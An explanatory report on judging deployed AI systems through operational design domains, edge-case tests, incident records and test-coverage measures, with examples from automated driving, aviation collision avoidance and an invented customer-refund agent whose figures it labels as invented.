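# Operational design domains, edge-case tests and incident records in judging deployed AI systems

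## What the three kinds of evidence are and how they fit together

An operational design domain is a statement of the conditions in which the makers of an AI system intend it to work. Edge-case tests put the system into rare and difficult situations where it may fail, and incident records describe what went wrong after people began to use it. Judging whether a deployed system is safe enough requires all three, because each leaves gaps that the others can help fill.

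Self-driving cars have the most complete public records, and regulators already ask for the three kinds of evidence together. The UN's rules for automated driving require manufacturers to run an audited safety management system, show that their test environments are credible, and keep monitoring and reporting how their vehicles perform on the road (UN News, 2026). Manufacturers must also describe the operational design domain and organise their evidence in a safety case, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's note on the draft of a global regulation. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

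### The operational design domain

The term "operational design domain" comes from the car industry. SAE International, which writes engineering standards for vehicles, first issued J3016, its standard on driving automation, in January 2014. That edition often used the term "driving mode", meaning a type of driving such as merging onto an expressway or crawling through a traffic jam. The next revision, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2016), replaced many of those uses with "operational design domain".

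SAE International's *J3016* (2021) defines an operational design domain as the operating conditions for which engineers specifically designed a driving automation system or one of its features. These include restrictions on environment, geography and time of day, and traffic or road characteristics that must be present or absent. One of the standard's examples is a vehicle that drives only within a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour.

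A system's actual operating conditions may fall inside or outside its stated domain. A domain exit occurs when a change in conditions, or an action by the system, takes it outside, and it can be hard to tell exactly when this happens. SAE International gives the example of a highway feature that needs clearly visible lane lines. The feature can continue over a short stretch of faded paint by using a digital map or the vehicle ahead as a guide, but if the lines stay obscured for longer, it prompts the human to take over. Under the standard, not every brief lapse counts as an exit, and the system determines when a change calls for a fallback. Two people reading the same driving log could therefore disagree about whether an event happened inside the domain.

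An operational design domain is a claim about a system, and defining one is not evidence that the claim is true. University of York guidance on autonomous vehicles divides the claim into three parts that each need evidence: the vehicle operates safely within the defined conditions, it detects when those conditions no longer hold, and it then reaches a safe state, for instance by handing control to a human driver. Developers who cannot show that the vehicle is safe enough within the conditions may have to narrow them.

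A system may not reliably detect when it has left its operational design domain. A car that should drive only on freeways, by day and in good weather might use satellite positioning to find its location and a camera to check for fog. If the camera's software learned its task from examples, it will make errors, so the domain check will too, as the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) points out. Engineers can tune the check to catch nearly every departure from the domain, but this causes more false alarms.

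*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) proposes operational design domains for AI systems in general, not only for driving. They would describe a system's application, the people involved and the interfaces through which it acts, among other things. Khlaaf compares this to aviation, where an authority certifies a particular design under specific requirements and has no standard procedure for a generic aircraft. She argues that without such limits, a general-purpose model has too many possible uses for anyone to assess its risk.

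### Edge-case tests

An edge case is a rare or extreme situation, or an unusual combination of circumstances, in which the system may fail. An edge case that somebody constructs on purpose is an adversarial case. Combinations are easy to overlook because each element may be familiar. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman gives the example of a person with a hand on a stop sign's pole. Any good set of training data will contain people, poles and stop signs, but the right response depends on how they are combined. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the pedestrian cross and then go. If the person is a construction worker holding the pole, the car should stay where it is until the worker flips the sign to "slow".

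Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, prefers to define an edge case as anything the training data under-represent, however common it is in the world. This definition covers a case his team found, in which a perception system struggled to detect people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training had included neither rain nor construction zones. The definition is less useful to an outside tester, who often cannot inspect the training data. It is also nearly circular, because Koopman holds that any mistake by the vehicle, short of an equipment defect, means it has met an edge case. With the wider definition, a tester can write down the situation before running any tests.

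Software and safety engineers have long tested systems at their extremes, a practice they call boundary testing or stress testing. AI developers often probe a language model for harmful outputs and call this red teaming, though Khlaaf thinks boundary or stress testing is probably the better name. The tester looks for failures, meaning behaviour that breaks a stated requirement, whether or not it causes harm.

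Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, showed the limits of testing with a hardware multiplier for 27-bit integers. Trying all 2^54 possible multiplications, at some tens of microseconds each, would have taken more than 10,000 years. He concluded that programmers can use testing "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". His remedy was to reason from the mechanism's structure instead of treating it as a closed box. This is mostly impossible for machine learning, so verification has to rest on testing. The designers of a model determine how it learns but not what it learns, as Khlaaf notes, and the National Academies report that formal proofs of robustness do not scale to large neural networks.

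A failed test shows that something can happen but not how often the situation comes up in use, and an unrealistic simulator may have contributed to the result. The proposed UN regulation calls for virtual, track and real-world testing, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary of the proposal, and this gives an assessor some means of checking simulated results against physical ones. A passed test is even weaker evidence, since it shows only that this version of the system coped with this case on this occasion. The value of a clean run of tests depends on their coverage, which is the share of the domain they have exercised by a stated measure.

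### Incident records

An incident is an event in real use that caused harm or broke a safety requirement, and a near miss is one that could have caused harm but did not. Systematic reporting of such events developed in aviation, where NASA has collected confidential accounts from pilots and controllers since 1976. Hospitals later adapted the practice to treatment errors.

An incident shows that an event can happen under actual operating conditions, which a test leaves uncertain. Near misses belong in the record because, as Koopman puts it, "Getting lucky doesn't scale." A car that runs a red light at an empty crossing has made the same mistake as one that hits a pedestrian there, and in a larger fleet, a car will eventually make that mistake when someone is crossing. Assessors use the term "significant incident" for an incident at or above a severity threshold, which they set before the assessment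 so that nobody can adjust it to suit the events.

Judging risk from a list of incidents requires knowing the system's exposure, meaning how often it meets a situation. Ten crashes in a thousand miles indicate a much higher risk than ten in a billion miles, though both lists are the same length. Assessors count exposure in miles, conversations, encounters or hours, and divide the number of incidents by it to get the incident rate.

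A short list of incidents can mean that the system is safe, that people did not report what they saw, or that the system has not been in use long enough for incidents to occur. Koopman compares severe crashes to the top prizes in a lottery. Someone who studies the results of a million tickets will probably find no $1 million prize, though such prizes exist and matter more than the small ones.

### The formula that joins them

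Safety engineers commonly measure a risk as the probability of a hazard multiplied by its severity, and Khlaaf carries this over to AI. A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm. With exposure included, and with the products added up over all situations, the result is the harm to expect over a period:

expected harm = Σ (exposure × probability of failure × severity) + harm outside the domain + harm in unlisted situations

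The sum (Σ) runs over a list of situations inside the domain. For each situation, exposure is the number of times the system meets it in the period, the probability of failure is the chance that the system fails on one such occasion, and severity is the average harm per failure, in the same unit throughout. The situations must not overlap, or the same failure will count twice. They need not be independent, since expected values add up either way. Dependence does affect how far the harm in a given month can differ from the expected figure. For example, if a trick for deceiving the system spreads among its users, many failures will happen at once.

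The written domain lists the situations in which the system is meant to operate and sets their boundary. Edge-case tests are used to estimate the probability of failure in situations too rare to wait for, and logs of ordinary use show how often each situation occurs. Incident records show how severe failures are, provide a check on the estimated probabilities, and give direct evidence about situations that nobody thought to list.

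The last two terms are the hardest to estimate. Harm outside the domain depends on how often the system leaves it, how often the system fails to detect that it has left, and what it does after leaving. Unlisted situations arise even inside the domain, because many applications operate in what the National Academies call open worlds, where novel objects, vehicles or diseases keep appearing. Koopman expects rare events on the road to have a heavy-tailed distribution, in which each event is very unlikely but there are so many that their combined risk is too large to ignore.

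Engineers can leave some known kinds of cases out of training and count how many of them the system recognises as new. This count is a fair estimate of how well the system will recognise new cases in deployment only if those cases resemble the ones left out, and the National Academies found that nobody can check this before deployment. An assessor who has no figure for these terms should still write them down, since leaving them out amounts to setting them at zero.

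### An invented example

Suppose a retailer runs a software agent that talks with customers and can issue refunds. The retailer and all the figures are invented. The agent handles 1 million conversations a month. The harm is a wrongful refund, and each one counts as one unit of severity.

| Situation | Share of traffic | Conversations a month | Probability of a wrongful refund | Expected wrongful refunds a month |
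|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests | 97% | 970,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.97 |
| Disputed orders | 2.9% | 29,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 2.9 |
| Deliberate manipulation | 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 10 |
| Total | 100% | 1,000,000 | about 1 in 72,000 | about 13.9 |

Attempts at manipulation make up one conversation in a thousand but cause about 72% of the wrongful refunds. Halving the agent's failure rate under manipulation would prevent five wrongful refunds a month, while handling every ordinary request correctly would prevent less than one.

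Test results can mislead when exposure is left out. On the same figures, a tester who draws 1,000 conversations at random from the traffic will find about one manipulation attempt and has about a 98.6% chance of seeing no wrongful refund. A tester who instead runs 1,000 realistic manipulation attempts will see about ten wrongful refunds. The second tester has found the main weakness, but reporting a 1% failure rate without saying how rare such attempts are in the traffic would overstate the overall rate by a factor of about 700.

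Exposure can also change while the software stays the same. If manipulation rose from 0.1% to 0.5% of traffic and ordinary requests fell to match, the retailer should expect about 54 wrongful refunds a month, nearly four times as many. The National Academies describe this effect in medicine, where an imaging system trained on data from a university hospital has a higher error rate at a hospital with a different mix of patients.

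The arithmetic is easy because the example supplies the probabilities. Khlaaf's framework does not cover how to estimate likelihoods, and she calls the probability of failure in AI systems an open problem. She also objects to equating safety with meeting requirements, since a system can meet its specification exactly and still do harm. If the retailer's refund policy is unfair to some customers, the table's total does not include the harm done by an agent that follows the policy perfectly. The table also leaves out customers whom the agent wrongly refuses. An assessor has to decide which harms count, and write requirements against them, before the formula can measure anything useful.

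### Verifiers and the steps of an assessment

A verifier is a person or organization outside the team that built a system who judges whether the system's risk is acceptable. An approval authority decides whether a product may enter use, as an aviation authority does when it certifies an aircraft design. A defect investigator examines products in use after people report problems. An independent auditor reviews the developer's processes and safety case, and an insurer prices the remaining risk based on both the expected loss and the spread of possible losses. Separation is useful inside a company too. The National Academies recommend that the staff who verify a machine-learning system work apart from those who specify and build it, and collect their own test data.

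An assessment that uses all the evidence has these steps:

1. Write a domain that people can test and enforce.
2. Measure how much of the domain the tests have covered.
3. Search for edge cases, including adversarial ones.
4. Estimate how often rare failures will occur in use.
5. Record incidents and near misses in a form that allows counting.
6. Calculate incident rates and compare them with a baseline.
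7. Trace incidents back to the domain and the tests.
8. Judge whether the risk of a significant incident is acceptable.

The work continues after a favourable judgement. Under the draft UN regulation, as Sidley explains it, manufacturers must investigate safety-relevant occurrences after release and use the findings to refine their account of the hazards. If the retailer discovered a new kind of wrongful refund, it would add a row to the table and a case to the tests.

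## Writing a domain that can be tested and enforced

A written domain is usable if two people who look at the same moment in a system's log agree on whether it falls inside. "City streets in good weather" fails this test, because one reader will count drizzle as good weather and another will not. "Streets with a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or less, and rainfall below 0.25 centimetres an hour" comes much closer. The writer of a domain has to decide:

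1. which attributes of the conditions to list;
2. which range of each attribute to permit;
3. which combinations to forbid, even where each part is acceptable alone;
4. how the system, or something around it, will detect each limit in operation;
5. what the system will do at a domain exit.

The ranges and combinations tell a tester which cases to try. Without detection and an exit behaviour, the domain is only a promise.

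### Choosing attributes and setting limits

One way to choose attributes is to work backwards from harm. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) did this in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* for automated valet parking, in which a car drives itself from a drop-off area to a free space. They listed what the car must be able to do, such as detecting an obstacle, and linked each ability to the broad conditions it depends on. Then they analysed one hazard, the car's failure to detect an object, using a fault tree, a diagram that breaks an unwanted event down into its possible causes. From these causes they identified measurable conditions. Detecting a pedestrian depends on rain, fog, snow, light and the angle of the sun, among other things, and braking in time depends on the road surface and the car's speed.

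Each attribute then needs a unit and limits. For the valet, light is measured in lux, rain in centimetres per hour and fog in metres of visibility. Light rain means less than 0.25 centimetres an hour, heavy rain means 0.77 or more, and the densest class of fog cuts visibility below 60 metres. If a domain excludes heavy rain in these terms, there is little room for dispute about whether the limit was exceeded, as long as someone measures the rainfall.

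Setting a separate range for each parameter permits every combination of values within those ranges, but real limits are seldom that independent. A car might cope with 50 kilometres per hour on a dry road and 20 on a wet one, but not with 50 on a wet one. EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, therefore asks developers in its concept paper on machine learning to define correlated ranges, where the limit on one parameter depends on the value of another.

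Some combinations of conditions need neither tests nor detection, because they cannot occur or cannot lead to harm. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) shows how to find them for VerticalCAS, a system under development that advises pilots how to avoid another aircraft by changing their vertical speed. Its written domain includes altitude differences of up to 1,500 feet, vertical speeds of up to 3,200 feet per minute for each aircraft, and up to 60 seconds until the two are closest. The aircraft can therefore close vertically at no more than 6,400 feet per minute, or about 107 feet per second. If their altitudes differ by 1,500 feet five seconds before they are closest, they can close only about 533 feet of that gap, so they cannot collide.

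A combination of conditions that can occur but that the system cannot handle needs a detector and a test of the system's exit from the domain. A combination that rarely appears in the data is not necessarily impossible, and an unlikely mixture of familiar conditions may be an edge case that a tester should try. Stefani and colleagues would remove an unlikely combination only if the certification authority accepts this, and they keep any combination whose relevance is uncertain. They also warn that a statistical link between two parameters may not be causal.

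For each limit, the writer names the sensor, software check or person that will detect when the system reaches it. Excluding a condition has no effect if nothing can detect it. A car cannot detect whether the driver in the next lane is drunk, so its domain has to include drunk drivers, and the car has to cope with them.

A vehicle that leaves its operational design domain does not always have to stop. In *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (2022), a report on low-speed automated vehicles commissioned by the UK Department for Transport, HORIBA MIRA expects one vehicle to have several domains for degraded operation, such as during a fault or bad weather. Each mode has a list of equipment that must be working. A shuttle that loses a sensor might then continue more slowly on an easier part of its route.

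### Standard lists of attributes

Developers of automated vehicles can start from existing taxonomies of driving conditions. The British Standards Institution published PAS 1883 in 2020, and the International Organization for Standardization followed with ISO 34503 in 2023. Both sort conditions into scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements. Scenery means fixed surroundings, such as road types, junctions and lane markings. Environmental conditions cover weather, light, particles such as smoke and dust, and connectivity. Dynamic elements include the surrounding traffic and the vehicle's own motion. ISO 34503 also sets requirements for the format in which a developer states the domain.

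These standards work as checklists. They do not set limits for any particular vehicle, but a developer who follows one has to say, for example, whether the vehicle may drive through smoke, and a missing answer is easy to spot.

Khlaaf offers a comparable list for AI systems in general, with five headings:

- **Application:** the field of use, such as law, health or finance, with a separate risk assessment for each intended use.
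- **Users and agents:** everyone with a part in the system, including people whose data it uses and people about whom it makes decisions. For any "human in the loop", the developer should say what that person is there to do, since the role may be anything from correcting errors to serving as a "warm body".
- **Vector:** the places where harm can enter or spread, such as sensors, training data, the model, its interfaces and the surrounding software.
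- **Protected characteristics:** age, disability, race, religion and others, because many harms of AI systems fall disproportionately on protected groups.
- **Assets:** what the organisation could lose, including data, money, computing power and staff.

Only some of these categories can have a permitted range. A retailer can restrict an agent to English, but it would be wrong, and often illegal, to restrict it to customers of one race. Assessors use protected characteristics to decide which groups to compare when measuring failures. Khlaaf says that assessors must consider every category, even one that does not look like a risk, and she expects organisations to add their own. Her list is therefore closer to an agenda for a risk assessment than to a finished boundary, and someone still has to turn "interfaces", for example, into a list of the tools that the system may call.

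### The demand for completeness in aviation

EASA defines an operational domain for the whole AI-based system and a more detailed operational design domain for the component that contains the learned model. For a camera system that helps pilots land, the first might be "daylight approaches to paved runways", while the second would specify the sun's elevation, the image brightness and the distance to the runway. Mistakes can arise in translating between the two, and Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, finds that EASA gives only limited guidance on how to do it.

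EASA wants the component's domain to be complete in two senses. First, experts in the system and in the learned component should review whether the list of parameters, their ranges and their interdependencies is correct and complete. Second, the test data should cover "the whole ODD", as Stefani and colleagues quote the agency. Engineers can calculate how completely the tests cover the domain once they have chosen a measure of coverage. They cannot calculate whether the list is missing a parameter nobody thought of, so reviewers have to rely on their experience and on records of past problems.

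Stefani and colleagues describe these demands as mandatory, which overstates their status. EASA's concept paper presents its objectives as a first set that anticipates future requirements. The agency opened a three-month consultation on its first regulatory proposal for AI in November 2025, according to AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025). The proposal contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which EASA drafted in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

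### Generic domains and particular sites

A manufacturer can describe a domain that fits many places, such as "urban roads with a limit of 30 miles per hour", but an operator runs the vehicle in one of them. HORIBA MIRA proposes that the operator also define a target operating domain, which identifies the actual route or area on the map. This route or area may not match what the manufacturer's engineers intended.

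The domain should name the place because a generic description leaves too much out. Two roads can share every attribute on a list and still differ in a blind exit from a school or a junction that local drivers habitually misuse. HORIBA MIRA argues in its report that a regulator should not approve a route in Milton Keynes based only on tests in Greenwich and Coventry. It recommends that developers do a significant share of full-system testing on the deployment route, and that the operator submit its own safety case alongside the manufacturer's.

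Software deployments also differ by site. A vendor may sell an agent for "online retail", but each retailer uses it with different tools, refund rules and customers. The vendor's tests support a claim about the generic product, so each retailer still needs evidence about its own installation.

### Deriving the domain from data

Experts struggle to write down limits that depend on many conditions at once. An alternative is to collect records of conditions in which the system should work and let software draw a boundary around them. In aviation, Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023) took a data-centred approach in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, whereas developers of road vehicles use scenarios. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) have since automated most of the work in *Defining Operational Conditions for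 Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*.

In their method, each record is a point in a space with one dimension per parameter. The software first sets some records aside for calibration, then removes duplicates from the others and treats what remains as anchors. Around each anchor it places a bell-shaped function that equals 1 at the anchor and falls towards 0 with distance. The value of this function at a new condition x is the condition's affinity to that anchor. With N anchors, the combined affinity is

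α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

and x counts as inside the domain if α(x) reaches a threshold. Suppose a condition has an affinity of 0.6 to one anchor, 0.5 to another and almost none to the rest. Its combined affinity is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. With a threshold of 0.75 it would be inside, although neither anchor would have been enough alone.

The software sets the width of each bell from the distance to the nearest other anchor. Anchors in crowded regions get wide bells and isolated ones get narrow bells, so a stray record brings little of the space around it into the domain. If the developers also have records of conditions that must stay outside, the software finds the record with the highest affinity and shrinks the bell that contributes most to that affinity. It repeats this until all of these records have affinities below a chosen maximum. It then uses the calibration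 records to set the threshold so that a future valid condition has at most a chosen probability, such as 10%, of falling outside. This guarantee assumes that future conditions come from the same mix as the calibration records.

Christensen and colleagues tried the method on artificial domains with known boundaries, including a ring, a banana shape and two separate blobs, and then on the vertical and horizontal parts of an aircraft collision-avoidance system. As anchors, they used 622,110 recorded states for the vertical part and 385,925 for the horizontal. They then generated a million conditions and compared the derived domain with the known one.

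More than 99% of the conditions the method accepted were inside the known domain. If it had accepted every condition, the share would have been 79% for the vertical part and 74% for the horizontal. But at the threshold for a 10% error, it accepted only 59% of the valid conditions for the vertical part and 46% for the horizontal, because the recorded states did not cover large parts of the known domain.

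The results also show that a simpler shape, the convex hull, accepts too much. A convex hull is the smallest shape without dents or holes that encloses all the records. When the researchers marked one region as forbidden, the hull wrongly accepted 54.7% of the held-out points from it. Their own method accepted 4.2% without records of that region and 0.55% with them.

The method's most serious limitation is that it finds where the data are dense, not where the system is safe. The derived domain includes any unsafe conditions among the accepted records and excludes valid conditions that nobody recorded. A retailer that derived a domain from its refund logs would include the frauds its staff had missed. Christensen and colleagues did not test how wrongly labelled records or changes in conditions after release affect the method, and they intend it to support expert judgement. Experts can supply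 the parameters and known exclusions, and the data can then reveal holes in the parameter space and where real use differs from what the experts expected.

### Whether a human description fits a learned system

Experts choose the parameters even when software sets the domain's boundary. Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, object that this may be the wrong starting point, because a learned component processes arrays of numbers rather than concepts such as roads or weather. People list fog and rain because human drivers find them difficult, but an image classifier may have trouble with other things. They show a photograph in which an object detector labelled street art on a building as a bus, a hazard that a careful engineer could leave out of even a long list of driving conditions.

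They also cite the 2018 fatal collision in Tempe, Arizona, in which an automated test car repeatedly changed its classification of a pedestrian pushing a bicycle and lost the information about the person's path. They think that tightening the written domain, testing more edge cases and adding training data will at best cover a few more cases, and may create false confidence. They would rather investigate the trained model to find out where it works, compare the result with the human description, and build safeguards for the gaps.

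They acknowledge that somebody would have to translate the model's internal representation into conditions a safety engineer can use, and that each round of retraining could move the boundary. They say they are unsure how feasible the approach is.

Simulation can partly solve this. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance redrew the valet's limits with a decision tree, a set of if-then rules that software learns from examples, using simulation runs that can show where the car fails to stay safe. The limits then come from the system's own behaviour, but people still need to check the rules. One published rule excludes brighter vehicle lighting when the sun is low. That could be a real quirk of the detector, the kind that worries Ryan and McDermid, or an accident of the sample. Two other rules contradict each other as printed. One excludes all speeds above 43.79 kilometres per hour in certain light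 and visibility, while the other permits speeds above 56.64 in the same conditions if the rain stays below a certain level. A simulator also can't reveal a problem with murals unless someone has included murals in it.

Another answer is that a written domain is useful regardless of how the model represents the world, because operators need limits they can observe and assessors need conditions they can count. A domain can set out where people may use a model even if it describes the model's weaknesses badly. This justifies the written domain as a boundary for use, but Ryan and McDermid's point about testing still holds. If failures do not cluster where people expect them, testers have to search ordinary conditions as well as fog and rain.

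### Detecting a domain exit

A runtime monitor checks whether a running system is still inside its domain. A monitor that relies on a learned classifier, like the freeway car's camera check for fog, also makes mistakes. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance combine readings of the environment with information about the model and its data in a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked events and their probabilities, to continuously estimate whether the valet's object detector is working correctly. Christensen and colleagues' affinity score can also serve as a monitor. Because the score falls gradually as conditions move away from the anchors, the developer can set a warning zone in which a vehicle slows down before it has to stop.

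A monitor can fail to detect that the system has left its domain, or it can stop the system needlessly. In an invented example, 2,000 of the million conversations that the retailer's agent handles each month leave its domain.

| Monitor setting | Exits caught | False alarms inside the domain | Missed exits a month | Needless stops a month | Share of stops that were necessary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
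| Lenient | 95% | 1% | 100 | 9,980 | 16% |
| Strict | 99% | 5% | 20 | 49,900 | 4% |

The strict setting prevents 80 missed exits but causes 39,920 more needless stops, or about 500 for each extra exit it catches. That could be worthwhile if a missed exit empties a bank account, but not if it only produces a clumsy answer in Portuguese. Needless stops can also be dangerous, since a car that halts on a motorway because it wrongly detects fog may be hit from behind. Staff who receive 25 needless handovers for every necessary one may stop reading them carefully.

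Christensen and colleagues' 10% figure limits how often the monitor rejects valid conditions, but it does not limit how often the monitor misses an exit from the domain. That rate depends on what lies outside the domain and on how well the developers' records represent it.

Ryan and McDermid ask whether a system can tolerate a single brief departure from its domain, or even fairly frequent ones. SAE International's example of a car that drives on past a short stretch of faded lane paint suggests that it sometimes can. When it can, the written limit should also include a duration, such as "lane lines missing for no more than two seconds". At 30 metres per second, the car covers 60 metres in that time, so its developer needs evidence that it can drive that far safely without lane lines.

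### Excluding the hard cases

Narrowing the domain can improve the test results without improving the system. In the retailer's example, ordinary requests, disputed orders and manipulation together lead to about 13.9 wrongful refunds a month. If the developer excludes customers who try to manipulate the agent, the figure inside the domain falls to about 3.9. The same 1,000 manipulative customers still write in every month, and the agent still wrongly refunds ten of them. Those refunds now count in the term for harm outside the domain instead of the sum over listed situations, and they may go unmonitored.

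Narrowing a domain reduces risk when something enforces the new limit. If a monitor caught 80% of the manipulation attempts and passed them to staff, the agent would face 200 attempts a month and pay about two of them. This estimate assumes that the attempts the monitor misses are no better at fooling the agent than the rest. For every exclusion, a verifier should therefore ask how often the excluded condition will arise, what will detect it, and what happens next. The same questions apply when a developer restricts a domain after an incident.

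The EU AI Act contains two concepts that make it harder for a provider to exclude a risk by defining a system's domain narrowly. The first is intended purpose, which is the use the provider intends for the system, including the specific context and conditions of use. The provider's sales material and public statements count as evidence of this purpose, along with the instructions and technical documents. A company that specifies a narrow domain in the manual but advertises an agent that "handles any customer problem" has widened the intended purpose. The second is reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. Providers of high-risk systems will have to assess the risks of both intended use and foreseeable misuse.

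Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse both differ from a domain. The intended purpose includes conditions of use, but the Act does not require the measured ranges and combinations that a tester needs. Misuse concerns how people or other systems use the product, so it does not cover conditions such as fog. A refund agent would probably not count as high-risk under the Act, but a verifier can still borrow its foreseeability test. It is foreseeable that some customers will lie to an agent that can pay them money, so the retailer has to assess that risk regardless of the instructions.

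### The refund agent's domain

The retailer's domain, again with invented limits, might look like this:

| Attribute | What the domain permits | How the retailer enforces or checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Customers logged in to their own accounts, including any who try to deceive the agent | Login system |
| Languages | English and Spanish | A language classifier reads each message |
| Tasks | Questions about orders, and refunds under the written refund policy | A topic classifier reads each message, and staff review a monthly sample |
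| Tools | Order lookup, refund request, handover to staff | The agent's account has no permission to use anything else |
| Payment limit | $100 per order, and never more than the customer paid | The payment system refuses larger sums |
| Data access | The logged-in customer's orders from the past 12 months | The database returns nothing else |
| Human approval | Required for any refund above $50 | The payment system waits for a member of staff |
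| Exit behaviour | Issue no refund, pass the conversation and the reason to staff, and record the exit | Testers force each kind of exit before release |

Under these limits, a customer with ten orders could still collect ten refunds of $49 without any person seeing them. The retailer therefore adds a rule that the agent may issue no more than three refunds to one customer in 30 days without approval, and the payment system counts the refunds.

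Ordinary software outside the model enforces most of the limits. A customer who persuades the agent to promise $5,000 will not receive it, because the payment system does not depend on what the agent accepts. But the retailer has to rely on classifiers to enforce limits on languages and tasks, so most of its missed exits and needless stops are likely to occur with these limits. A good first test is a customer who switches from Spanish to Catalan halfway through a message.

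An agent can stay inside its domain and still make wrong decisions. If a customer lies about a broken kettle and gets $40 back, the agent has paid a wrongful refund without crossing any limit in the table.

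## Measuring how much of the domain has been tested

Testers of the retailer's agent know how many conversations they have run, but to work out what share of the domain those conversations cover, they have to divide the domain into parts they can count and decide whether to weight every part equally.

### Counting combinations

Suppose the testers describe each conversation by ten attributes, such as language, task, refund size and age of the order, and allow four values for each. This gives 4^10 = 1,048,576 combinations. At one minute per test, trying each combination once would take about two years, and an eleventh attribute would raise that to about eight.

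Pairwise testing aims to cover only every pair of values. Ten attributes with four values each form 45 pairs of attributes, and each of those has 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of values, so there are 720 value pairs to cover. Each conversation has a value for all ten attributes, so it covers 45 value pairs. The testers need at least 16 conversations, because each one covers only one of the 16 value pairs for, say, language and task. Software can usually find a few dozen tests that cover all 720. A covering array is a compact set of tests that includes every combination of values of a chosen size, such as every pair.

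The same idea extends to larger combinations. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines combinatorial coverage as the proportion of valid combinations of t values that appear in a set. Continuous quantities, such as refund amounts, first have to be divided into ranges.

| Values combined | Combinations to cover | Fewest tests that could cover them |
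|---|---|---|
| 2 | 720 | 16 |
| 3 | 7,680 | 64 |
| 4 | 53,760 | 256 |
| 6 | 860,160 | 4,096 |
| All 10 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |

Pairwise tests can miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions combine. For example, the agent might pay wrongful refunds only when a customer writes in Spanish, disputes the order and paid with a gift card. The tests will include each pair of these conditions but may never include all three together. Thirty tests contain at most 30 × 120 = 3,600 of the 7,680 triples, so they leave more than half untried even if their pairwise coverage is 100%.

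Whether this matters depends on how many conditions usually combine to cause a failure. In *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, the US standards institute NIST summarises its studies from 1999 to 2004, which found that one or two parameters caused most software failures and that progressively fewer failures involved three or more. It concludes that testing all pairs of values is not enough, but that testing all combinations of four to six values is "effectively exhaustive", within reason. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) cites a similar finding that combinations of two to four inputs reveal more than 90% of software failures.

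This evidence comes mostly from conventional software, where a failure often depends on a few explicit conditions in the code. A neural network has no such conditions, and its failures may depend on details of an image or a sentence that no attribute describes. In *Assured Autonomy through Combinatorial Methods*, Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues (2024) claim only that ideas from combinatorial testing can add confidence in autonomous systems.

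Some scores combine several kinds of coverage. *WM-Cov* (2026), a method for driving simulators, takes a weighted average of coverage of single attributes and coverage of selected pairs. If the tests include every value of each attribute but only half of the selected pairs, equal weights give a score of 75%, which doesn't show that half the pairs are untested. A verifier should ask for the two figures separately.

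### A coverage score for collision avoidance

According to Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, EASA anticipates pairwise coverage of a domain's parameters in its concept paper. In their study of VerticalCAS, the researchers set a stricter target of testing every combination of all the parameters, except combinations that cannot occur or cannot lead to harm.

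Their method starts by merging related parameters, such as the type and intensity of precipitation, if this hides no difference that matters for safety. Engineers then work out how the remaining parameters depend on each other and use this to remove combinations. Only then do they divide each parameter into bins, with narrower bins where a small change matters more for safety. A combination of bins counts as covered when at least one recorded state falls into it. The score is

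coverage = covered combinations ÷ all combinations left after the removals

and the target is 1. The software also lists the missing combinations, which engineers can turn into new scenarios.

VerticalCAS has five variables. The researchers used 100 bins for the difference in altitude, 32 for each aircraft's vertical speed, 60 for the seconds until the aircraft are closest and 9 for the system's previous advice, for a total of 55,296,000 combinations. They then gave the other aircraft's vertical speed a single bin because it was constant throughout their scenarios. They did the same for the previous advice, which mainly keeps the system from switching back and forth. This left 100 × 32 × 60 = 192,000 combinations.

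They then applied two constraints. One removed altitude differences that the aircraft cannot close in time. Because the other aircraft flies level, they close at no more than 53.3 feet per second, half the rate possible when both change altitude. The researchers count a difference of 100 feet or less as a near collision. The largest difference that can still matter t seconds before the closest point is therefore

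min(1,500, 100 + 53.3 × t) feet

At 26 seconds or more, this is nearly the whole range. The other constraint removed states in which the aircraft were already moving apart vertically. The two constraints left 76,416 combinations.

The researchers had 1.97 million recorded states from earlier work, but these covered only 6,455 of the 192,000 combinations, or 3.36%. Applying the constraints left 76,416 combinations, of which the states covered 2,001, or 2.62%. The score fell because the constraints removed 60% of all combinations but 69% of the covered ones. A low score was unsurprising because nobody had designed the scenarios to cover the domain, and the list of 74,415 uncovered combinations is more useful than the percentage.

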